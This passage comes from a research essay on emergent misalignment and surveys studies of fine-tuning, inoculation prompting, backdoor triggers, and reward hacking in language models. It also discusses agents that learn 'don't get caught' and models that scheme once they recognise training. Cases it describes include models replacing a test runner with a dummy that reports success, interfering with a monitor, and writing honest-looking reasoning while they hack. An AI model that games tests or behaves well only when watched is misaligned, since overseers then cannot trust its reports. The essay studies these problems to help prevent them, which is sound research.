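They also trained a model to the narrow solution, then removed the penalty and continued training. The model became broadly misaligned. The shop model with a squared loss would have stayed where it was, but the loss used for language models still had a nonzero slope, and further training moved the model down it to the general solution.

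In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested why the general solution has a lower loss. A narrowly misaligned model has to detect whether a question is medical before it gives bad advice, and any mistake raises its loss sharply. If a general model always gives the bad answers in the training data a probability of 90%, its average loss is 0.11. Suppose a narrow model gives them 99% on 19 questions out of 20, but misses that the other question is medical and gives the bad answer 1%. Its average probability is higher, at 94%, but so is its average loss, at 0.24.

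This is a hypothesis, and one commenter objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. Another replied that a little uncertainty would be enough, since the narrow model would have to hedge whenever a question was borderline. The hypothesis could also explain the difference in stability, because noise can disrupt the narrow model's recognition of the subject as well as its bad advice.

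The general solution may also be efficient because the model is unusually sensitive to the direction it uses. Even on medical questions, it changed the output probabilities about twice as much as the narrow solution did. This sensitivity would correspond to a large p in the linear model.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 training schedules on one model and one dataset, looking for one that would avoid the trade-off between broad alignment and low training loss. None gave better broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss.

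Repeating a few examples many times could also produce a narrow result. The smallest LoRA could learn a narrow solution from about 4 examples, and the larger one from 15 to 25. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. This resembles memorising exceptions more than learning a rule about medicine.

### Inoculation prompting

The class control suggests that changing the request while leaving the answers alone can also limit the spread. Two teams independently developed this idea in 2025 under the name inoculation prompting. They trained with prompts that included an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then tested without that instruction.

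In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested the technique on harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

They then trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without the instruction, the models still wrote insecure code but rarely gave misaligned answers to other questions. This result is close to the narrow solution of Turner and colleagues, but the training did not penalise changes elsewhere. The same instruction also reduced the spread to other questions from two other datasets, including one in which the assistant only expressed odd tastes in art and music.

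Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which leaves less for the model to learn. The linear model gives a simple version of this. If the instruction already produces a fraction E of the required behaviour, and r is now the strength of the instruction as a feature, then

share that spreads = (1 − E) · p² / (p² + r²)

With equal strengths and E = 0.9, 5% of the behaviour spreads, compared with 50% when E is 0.

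In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four other problems: code that passes only the visible test, flattery, toxic replies and a shortcut in restaurant reviews. Reviews that mentioned ambience had high ratings in the training data but low ratings in the test data. Telling the model during training that such reviews had higher ratings made it rely less on mentions of ambience afterwards.

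Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But with one base model, no instruction drew out code that passed only the visible test, and several still reduced that behaviour after training. Small changes in wording could have a large effect. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". In two settings, preliminary results suggested that the protection weakened with longer training.

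### Does the instruction become a trigger?

There is a second possible explanation. The instruction appears in every bad example, so it could become a trigger for the bad behaviour.

The meaning of the instruction matters, so not just any constant feature can serve as the trigger. Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string did not reduce emergent misalignment, and neither did a placebo that closely resembled a successful instruction but did not mention flawed code. In another experiment, they first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although a similar instruction about a character who used capitals was less effective.

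These results do not rule out a trigger. In the linear model, a meaningless string has E = 0 and is probably a faint feature. If r = 0.3 and p = 1, 92% of the behaviour still spreads. A meaningful instruction can reduce how much the model has to learn, and can also be a strong enough feature to account for much of what remains.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested for a trigger directly in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tried other instructions. The model gave misaligned answers even when the new instruction was harmless, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instruction did not cause misaligned answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

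Another experiment used training data that leads a model to call itself Hitler when a question has a particular format. Without inoculation, the model did so in 31% of answers. Of ten new models trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", nine almost never claimed to be Hitler when given no instruction at test time, but did so nearly every time when given the training instruction. Some also did so quite often when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

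That last result is hard to explain if the instruction only makes the training answers less surprising, because the new instruction calls for the opposite. It suggests that the behaviour had become tied partly to the wording. With a different training instruction, the trigger was narrower, and only very similar wording brought the behaviour back.

Dubiński and colleagues also returned to the class control. As before, GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code requested for a class gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. The rate stayed near zero for a model trained on secure code and was 0.3% for GPT-4o trained on the class data. In GPT-4.1, at least, the class framing in training made some of the misalignment depend on a similar framing in the prompt, rather than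 preventing it.

Training a model on its own answers weakened the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly and fine-tuned it on the results. When given that instruction again, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the wrong answers. Harmless and opposite versions of the instruction had no effect on the model trained on its own answers. A model should assign higher probability to its own answers, so training on them leaves less of a change to attach to any feature of the prompt.

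### Adding examples of normal behaviour

The linear model predicts that contrast data will limit a change to whatever distinguishes the bad examples from the good ones. Dubiński and colleagues mixed harmful and harmless training data in several ways. The table gives the share of GPT-4o's answers that were misaligned.

| Training data | Ordinary questions | Questions resembling the harmful data |
|---|---|---|
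| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | almost 0% | 0.41% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4 to 8.7% on three questions |

For the first three rows, the researchers asked for answers in the form of a Python string so that the questions resembled the harmful data. Making as few as one in ten training examples an ordinary chat nearly eliminated misalignment on ordinary questions, but misalignment remained on questions that asked for a Python string.

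The fish recipes show that contrast data can narrow the trigger for misbehaviour without confining the misbehaviour to what the harmful examples taught. Those examples taught the model only to add poison to fish dishes, but it also gave misaligned answers to someone bored on a fishing trip and to someone who wanted to make money in the maritime industry.

Mixing in ordinary chat confined the effect of insecure code much more easily than mixing in good advice confined the effect of bad medical advice, possibly because code looks very different from chat, while medical advice looks much like other advice. In the linear model, a less distinctive context means a smaller r. Studies disagree about the effect of mixing in harmless data, and *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traced much of this disagreement to the length of the test prompts.

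### When dilution strengthens the effect

Contrast data can also bring out a behaviour that barely showed before. Clarke and colleagues found this pattern in language models as well as in the handwritten-digit experiment described earlier. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user called Michael, each answered with an outdated bird name. At most 10% of the model's later answers to Michael on other subjects sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 requests from other users to the training data, answered with modern bird names, raised this to 71.9%. The model rarely answered other users that way.

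An inoculation instruction could play the same role as Michael's name. The researchers trained the model on answers that exploited a flawed grading rule, under an instruction to do so. Only 6.7% of its answers under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When 20% of the data were such answers and the rest were normal answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation instruction and was 4.5% under the ordinary one. Maths problems did not work as contrast data, and the rate with them was 6.0%.

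This agrees with the shop model's prediction about contrast data. Without contrast data, if the task has strength t and the trigger has strength g, the share of the behaviour that attaches to the trigger is exactly g²/(t² + g²) in the shop model and at most that in the regression model of Clarke and colleagues.

The models differ once contrast data are present. The amount of contrast data affects the trigger's final strength in the regression model, but only the speed of learning in the shop model without weight decay. The bird-name results look more like the regression model, although adding data also lengthened training. The instruction experiment avoids that confound because every run had the same number of steps.

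Neither model accounts for how much the choice of optimiser matters. When Clarke and colleagues replaced their usual optimiser, AdamW, with plain gradient descent on small batches, the bird-name model still learned the 19th-century style but no longer used it only for Michael. The shop model uses plain gradient descent, so it may have predicted the main result partly by luck.

### How general is the effect?

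Emergent misalignment does not appear in every model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models separately on secure and insecure code, with two runs of each, and compared their completions of 240 neutral sentences. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, the two largest instruction-trained models among those affected, were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs. Three others were significantly more misaligned in one run. Across the open models and GPT-4o, the effect increased with model size (correlation 0.67).

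The dataset mattered as much as the model. In a second set of experiments, all 12 models did significantly worse on the same sentences after training on reckless medical advice. Many of those sentences concern harm and safety, so part of the decline may reflect what the models learned directly from the medical advice rather than a spread to new subjects.

Most answers also stay normal, even in GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions behind the 20% figure after seeing interesting answers to them, while the 48 questions fixed in advance gave a rate of about 6%. But a broad underlying change can still produce a low rate. Suppose a model writes insecure code 5% of the time and gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time. If fine-tuning multiplied the odds of every kind of bad behaviour by 76, those rates would rise to 80% for insecure code but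 only 7% for harmful answers.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before misalignment became statistically significant. They conclude that the broad effect comes from training for too long. Evans reported that the probabilities of misaligned answers and insecure code began to rise together very early in training. By the same arithmetic, a single broad change could produce both results. If the odds in the example rose another tenfold, insecure code would go from 80% to 98% and harmful answers from 7% to 43%. The coding score would have almost levelled off by the time harmful answers became common.

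Stopping early may still be useful in practice. In five of the seven affected runs, it avoided detectable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding performance. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance.

### Was the broad trait already there?

The most serious limit on what this case shows is that pre-training may have made general misbehaviour unusually easy to learn. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the features behind this misbehaviour in GPT-4o, using a dictionary built from pre-training data. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed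 such answers.

A commenter on the post by Turner and colleagues suggested that such a feature might arise because, in the text a model learns from, characters who do one sort of bad thing often do others, so a single feature for "bad character" helps to predict what comes next. Another commenter suspected that the new model might simply be recovering the short instruction to be subtly harmful that GPT-4o had followed when it wrote the bad advice in the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues have evidence against this as a full explanation. They rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers without showing it any, and it also became broadly misaligned.

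Giordani proposes that safety training overrides a model's older behaviour, and that fine-tuning on insecure code mainly erodes this training, so the older behaviour returns. In the tests, the misaligned model and the original pre-trained model gave similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the assistant model gave it a low probability. Eroded safety training cannot fully explain the misalignment, because Evans reports emergent misalignment in pre-trained models that had never had assistant training. Wang and colleagues also found about as much of it in a version of GPT-4o without safety training as in the ordinary version.

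The broad change is easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues restored normal answers with about 200 harmless examples, each of which contradicted the model's new malicious habit. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 such examples, but these suppressed the habit less completely when questions looked like code, and traces of it remained there.

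## Agents penalised in every episode

Fine-tuning usually shows a model the right answer to every example, but the agent in the training shop has to find it by trial and error. It gains or loses points for its actions, so its own behaviour determines what it can learn from.

The logistic version of the shop model, with nine context features, shows the effect. Let p be the probability that the agent steals, and let each theft cost one point. On average, each episode then lowers every active weight by

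learning rate × p × (1 − p)

If w starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the agent steals in 73% of episodes at first. After about 110 episodes the rate is down to 1%, but w is still 0.44. Bringing w to 0 takes roughly another 8,000 episodes, in which the agent steals only four or five times. Every theft is penalised, but the agent soon steals so rarely that the penalties reduce its remaining inclination very slowly.

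### "Don't steal" or "don't get caught"

The conversation between Alexander and Yudkowsky that inspired the shop example began with a story about children, which Alexander attributes to psychologists. In it, parents punish a child for stealing, and the child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". Most people end up with at least some real aversion to theft, while a few, such as sociopaths, learn only not to get caught. Alexander understood Yudkowsky to expect AIs to turn out like the sociopaths, and asked why they wouldn't internalise the rule as most children do.

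Yudkowsky replied that punishment works on children only because of what is already in them. Some animals grow a thicker coat in cold weather, but the cold doesn't contain the instructions for making fur, and another species in the same cold may not grow one. In the same way, a good upbringing assembles moral feelings from parts that humans are born ready to develop.

Alexander suggested a simpler explanation, in which a five-year-old tries both rules but is bad at judging when its parents will find out, so it gets caught even when it feels safe. The child finds that "never steal" works better and never revises it. The equivalent in the shop would be episodes in which the agent sees no one and still loses the points. Yudkowsky rejected this account of stealing because he thinks people have innate machinery for dealing with cheating. But he accepted that a child could learn in this way never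 to press a red button, and never discover that pressing it is fine if you also press the blue one.

Part of his evidence was the Wason selection task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test an if-then rule. They do poorly when the rule is about numbers and colours, and much better when it is about under-age drinking. The usual explanation is that people have a built-in cheat detector. One reader gave the task to text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, which failed a standard version all ten times and solved a version about hands on hot stoves nine times out of ten. The model has no evolved cheat detector, and hot stoves have nothing to do with cheating, so familiarity may be enough to improve performance. But the new wording also specified the danger to check for, which made the task easier.

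Another reader doubted that childhood lessons stick in the way both men assumed, and thought a child punished at home mainly learns how to behave there. The reader's reasons were that people behave differently with parents, friends and colleagues, and often slip back into their childhood roles when they visit family.

In the conversation, Alexander and Yudkowsky said little directly about exceptions. Alexander asked whether animals such as bats were too dumb to use an "unless I get caught" term, so that evolution made them actually moral. Yudkowsky answered that evolution generally builds local instincts, because it is easier to produce an animal that dislikes rotten food than one that wants many descendants and knows that rotten food gets in the way. He added that humans arguably do have an imperfect "unless I get caught" term, which shows when children test what they can get away with.

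### Seven and a half megabytes

To explain why AI would be different, Yudkowsky estimated how much genetic information specifies the brain's wiring. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, each with four possibilities, which makes 750 megabytes. If 90% of that is junk and a tenth of the rest wires the brain, the wiring code takes up 7.5 megabytes. This code arose through random mutations, most of which take hundreds or thousands of generations to spread, and each new ability developed from parts that already existed.

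His example is empathy. Early humans already predicted what others would do by running their own brains in a kind of pretend mode. A very simple addition to this old machinery was enough to make them also feel a little of what they imagined others feeling, so that they winced when a rock landed on another person's foot. Someone who feels this is better at doing favours and earning them in return.

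Yudkowsky does not set the argument out in steps, but it seems to run as follows:

1. What a learner takes from punishment depends on its built-in structure as well as on the punishment.
2. Evolution had to fit the human structure into a few megabytes by reusing old parts.
3. Under those limits, feeling what others feel was a cheap way to make people cooperate.
4. Gradient descent adjusts a far larger network directly, under different conditions, so nothing steers it towards the same solution.
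5. We therefore shouldn't expect an AI punished for stealing to develop the aversion that most children do.

An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses by Yudkowsky's figure, or 1.7 million for every bit of wiring code. Even if there were ten times as much code, there would still be 170,000 synapses per bit, so the genome cannot specify them one by one.

Several readers objected to the comparison in the fourth step. They argued that the genome sets up a brain that then learns from experience, so it corresponds to the training code, and the weights correspond to what a person learns during life. The training code, which specifies the network's layout, the learning rule and the reward function, is also small. If they are right, the question is whether engineers could write the right few megabytes of code. This is close to what Alexander asked when he proposed copying the design that evolution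 had found. Yudkowsky thought the answer was obviously no. He said that a human lifetime of experience is not even in the right format for gradient descent, and that nobody can yet explain how genes build empathy.

The conclusion is also weaker than the worry that prompted it, because it gives a reason not to count on agents learning "don't steal" but no reason to expect "don't get caught" instead. One reader asked why training might not produce honesty anyway, since lies, unlike the truth, have to be kept consistent with one another. The reader was objecting to anyone who confidently put the chances of that outcome below 10%, not predicting it.

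Yudkowsky also does not claim that gradient descent would leave an inclination to steal in place and add an exception to it. He said he understood why humans learn one rule rather than the other, and Alexander asked him to explain. They then discussed a confusion between what evolution learns and what a child learns, and moved on.

Yudkowsky came closest to the question later, when they discussed Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and making things. He imagined a specialised program trained on the game's achievements. As long as the tests matched the training exactly, he argued, any fault that would show up in a test would probably have shown up in training too, where gradient descent could remove it. Other faults could remain. A human would see only brilliant play, while a superintelligence would notice all kinds of odd behaviour. This agrees with the shop model, in which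 the slope falls to zero once the training results are good. His argument doesn't settle whether the oddities would include old inclinations with something cancelling them.

### Fitting the reward too closely

Trainers can penalise only what they observe, so a rule that fits the penalties perfectly may not be the rule they wanted. Suppose an agent gains one point for an undetected theft and loses ten for a detected one. If someone watches every episode, "never steal" and "don't get caught" both score zero. If 5% of episodes are unwatched and the agent can tell which ones, "don't get caught" scores an average of 0.05 points more per episode, and training favours it.

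Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes this as a dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. He considers a hypothetical AI that learns like a brain, with one process that improves its picture of the world and another that shapes its desires to match the reward. If the second process runs too long, the desires also fit the reward function's mistakes. An AI rewarded for positive human feedback might then force people to give it. If the process stops too early, the desires depend on accidents of training and may rest on vague concepts that give strange results in new situations.

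Byrnes doubts that the intended rule is simpler and that training would therefore find it first and pick up the exceptions only later. "Don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects an AI to learn the second first, because the other person's annoyance is what the AI observes. In that case, neither early stopping nor weight decay would help.

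Byrnes thinks people partly escape the problem because some of their learning switches off. We learn compassion from people who are physically present, and he suggests that the brain does not update that learning when nobody is there. Getting away with hurting an absent friend therefore doesn't teach us that it was fine. For example, he would refuse to destroy a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse, even if nobody would find out, though he has never been punished for harming aliens. A trainer could imitate this by not updating an agent on episodes that nobody checked. That would remove the reward for undetected theft, but it would not teach the agent that theft is wrong.

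### Does the rule end with the episode?

An agent could also learn a rule that applies only during training. In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Carlsmith examines the related question of whether an agent's goal ends with the episode. An agent trained to collect gold coins might want coins only in the current episode or over all time. Both goals earn the same reward unless the agent gets a chance to give up coins in the current episode for more coins after it ends.

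Carlsmith's main reason to expect the longer goal is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model could naturally learn to want to solve a maths problem, and if it has five minutes to work on it, it need not stop caring when the time is up. Making it indifferent to everything afterwards would take extra training. But training never directly rewards a concern for later episodes, and penalises it whenever it interferes with the current task. For example, a model that spends its five minutes writing an impassioned letter asking the world to solve the problem within a century loses the reward.

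He also points out that a goal can be short-term without mentioning time. A model's goal might be to make each answer honest, whatever happens as a result. An episode is also measured in calendar time, but a model may count keystrokes, words or steps in a simulation. A limit learned in those units could mean something quite different in the outside world.

Another argument, from an online discussion of how goals persist, is that an agent's feedback doesn't vary with how it behaves across episodes. The agent therefore has no more reason to develop machinery that responds to the boundary between episodes than machinery that responds to a random pattern of bits. This suggests that whatever it learned inside the episodes will persist outside them. For the thief, that could be either restraint or a habit of stealing.

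In the shop model, a stronger context feature preserves more of the old inclination. If the only such feature is being in training, and the agent barely notices it, representing it with a strength of 0.1, about 1% of the inclination to steal survives. At a strength of 1, half survives, so an agent that clearly recognises training can keep much of the inclination and refrain from stealing only during training.

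Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between models with and without situational awareness, meaning an understanding of their own position, including the training process. Before the gold-coin agent has this understanding, trainers can offer it a trade of coins now for coins later and penalise it for accepting. Afterwards, an agent that wants coins over all time might refuse the trade so that training doesn't change its goal. Its good behaviour would then be part of a plan, rather than the result of a separate set of cancelling connections.

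Gradient descent may have trouble building such a plan from nothing, because each small change has to improve the reward. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. Probably no tiny adjustment to his synapses would make him devoted to the far future. Carlsmith is reluctant to rely on this argument, since people have also wrongly thought that eyes could not evolve in small steps. The difficulty doesn't arise in the shop model, where a trigger already exists and making it slightly stronger helps at once. It could arise for an agent that has no representation of being caught.

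### One false sum

An intelligent agent may also notice its own exceptions and reason about them. Yudkowsky asked people to explain why it would be hard to build a generally intelligent AI that believed 222 + 222 = 555.

If the rest of the AI's arithmetic stays the same, the belief that 222 + 222 = 555 implies other false statements. Adding 1 to each 222 gives 223 + 223 = 557. The AI also knows that 111 + 111 = 222 and that four 111s make 444, so 444 = 555. Subtracting 444 from both sides and dividing by 111 gives 0 = 1, from which it can prove that any two numbers are equal.

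Observation also contradicts the belief, because whenever the AI puts two piles of 222 apples together and counts them, it gets 444. An AI that corrects its mistakes would correct this one, unless its designers prevented it from changing the belief and from removing that safeguard.

The designers could make this consistent by defining a new operation that works like addition except for this one pair of numbers. But the AI would have little use for it. It could use ordinary addition under another name, or multiply both numbers by four, add them and divide the result by four. It might conclude that people want a memorised reply to one odd question, answer "555" when they ask, and use 444 in all its plans.

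The networks trained on wrong sums ended up in much the same position without any reasoning. Du and colleagues' model, for example, gave its memorised answers while still computing the correct ones internally. A network can easily store a false answer if nothing makes it compare that answer with its others. The reasoner in the thought experiment does compare them, but it still keeps the false answer as something to say.

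An inclination is harder to refute than a sum. Neither "I want this, but not while someone is watching" nor "I never steal" contradicts a fact, so evidence alone will not remove either. The closer parallel to a sum's truth is an inclination's usefulness. If taking things helps with most of what an agent wants, a bare ban on stealing resembles the false sum, and the agent may keep planning ways to get the goods that don't count as theft.

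### Moving the coin

Experiments with game-playing agents show which of two rules an agent learns when both earn the same reward. In the best-known experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a game called CoinRun. Only the coin had ever earned the agent points, but when the coin was moved, the agent generally ran past it.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, so its results can be mistaken for partial success. In a rerun described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

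Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of the same agent had learned different rules. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, which guides the actor's training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest when the agent was touching the end wall. But when the researchers made that wall passable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned "go right", while the critic had learned something like "reach the wall". Different parts of an agent that has stopped stealing might likewise have learned different rules.

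The amount of variety needed to correct the rule differed between tasks. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made a large difference. Shah and colleagues got the same kind of improvement by spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level. The agent learned to find coins anywhere, although it had never seen one on the left during training. A maze task needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using location as a guide until that area was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably led to the reward.

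In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When later offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learns.

These agents did not start with a habit that every episode then penalised, so the experiments are better evidence of where a new rule will apply than of what happens to an old one. For the thief, they suggest that a few unattended episodes with the usual penalty could have a large effect, but that trainers can't assume a fixed number will be enough.

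### Safe in chat, less safe at work

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from the company's training that allowed such tricks. For instance, a model could end the program with a success signal before the tests had run. Models that learned these tricks also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as committing sabotage and cooperating with malicious users.

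The researchers then gave the models ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests, where a model carries out a task over many steps. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this context-dependent misalignment.

This is the closest real example of the shop and the warehouse. The safety training took place only in chat, and the restraint it produced held much better in chat than outside it. The 70% is the worst case, not an average. The tests measure only behaviour, so they cannot show whether, in chat, the safety training suppressed a general tendency or replaced it with a narrower one.

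*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) lists three remedies that worked in the Anthropic study: preventing the hacking, more diverse safety training, and inoculation prompting. More diverse safety training amounts to penalising theft in many kinds of shop. But it may not be enough against a trigger that the trainers don't know about. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in an experiment that Dubiński and colleagues discuss, deliberately taught models to misbehave when the input contained a trigger. Under some conditions the behaviour survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and training on inputs chosen to provoke it.

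### Do other models behave the same way?

Two attempts to reproduce the Anthropic result with open models found much less misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models at the UK AI Security Institute. In one version, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing three coding tricks. Both Olmo models then learned to use the tricks, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table gives misalignment rates for the Olmo runs.

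| Model and run | Overall | Standard questions used by Betley and colleagues | "Frame Colleague" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 2.5% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 3.5% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 2.1% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 2.7% | 15% |

Most of the increase came from a single test, and two runs of the same model could differ greatly on it. The 65% also overstates the effect of hacking, because the same model became slightly more misaligned when trained without any opportunity to hack. With the larger Olmo model, the documents had raised the overall score before any reinforcement learning.

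In the other version, Golechha and colleagues described the tricks in the prompt and told the models not to use them. The tricks still earned the reward, so training repeatedly contradicted the instruction. All four models learned to hack under most settings. Penalising drift from the original model did not stop the hacking, but it unexpectedly led the models to describe an honest attempt to solve the problem in their written reasoning. Someone who monitored only that reasoning could have concluded that the models had stopped hacking.

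Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 using only reinforcement learning, without documents about hacking. The coding tasks were more varied, and both models learned to cheat. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, and once replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The models also cheated more on some new tasks. On others they gave up after one attempt, or never looked for the file that calculated their score.

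On the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study, both models scored about zero, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor, as it had before training. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned tricks for particular situations, without a general drive for reward or a bad character. Both models can become more widely misaligned, as they did after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples like those of Betley and colleagues. But nearly all the tasks involved software, and the researchers acknowledge that their training may have been too weak or too short to produce a broader change.

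They also tried to provoke one by adding a prompt, partway through training, that said reward hacking was evil and the model must never do it. Hacking briefly became less common, then recovered because it was still rewarded. The model had learned to disregard a forceful instruction in these tasks, but after about 50 steps its measured behaviour elsewhere was unchanged, except that it hacked slightly more on one outside test. It never mentioned the instruction in its reasoning, though, so it may only have learned to ignore that text, which would be a much smaller change than deciding to disobey.
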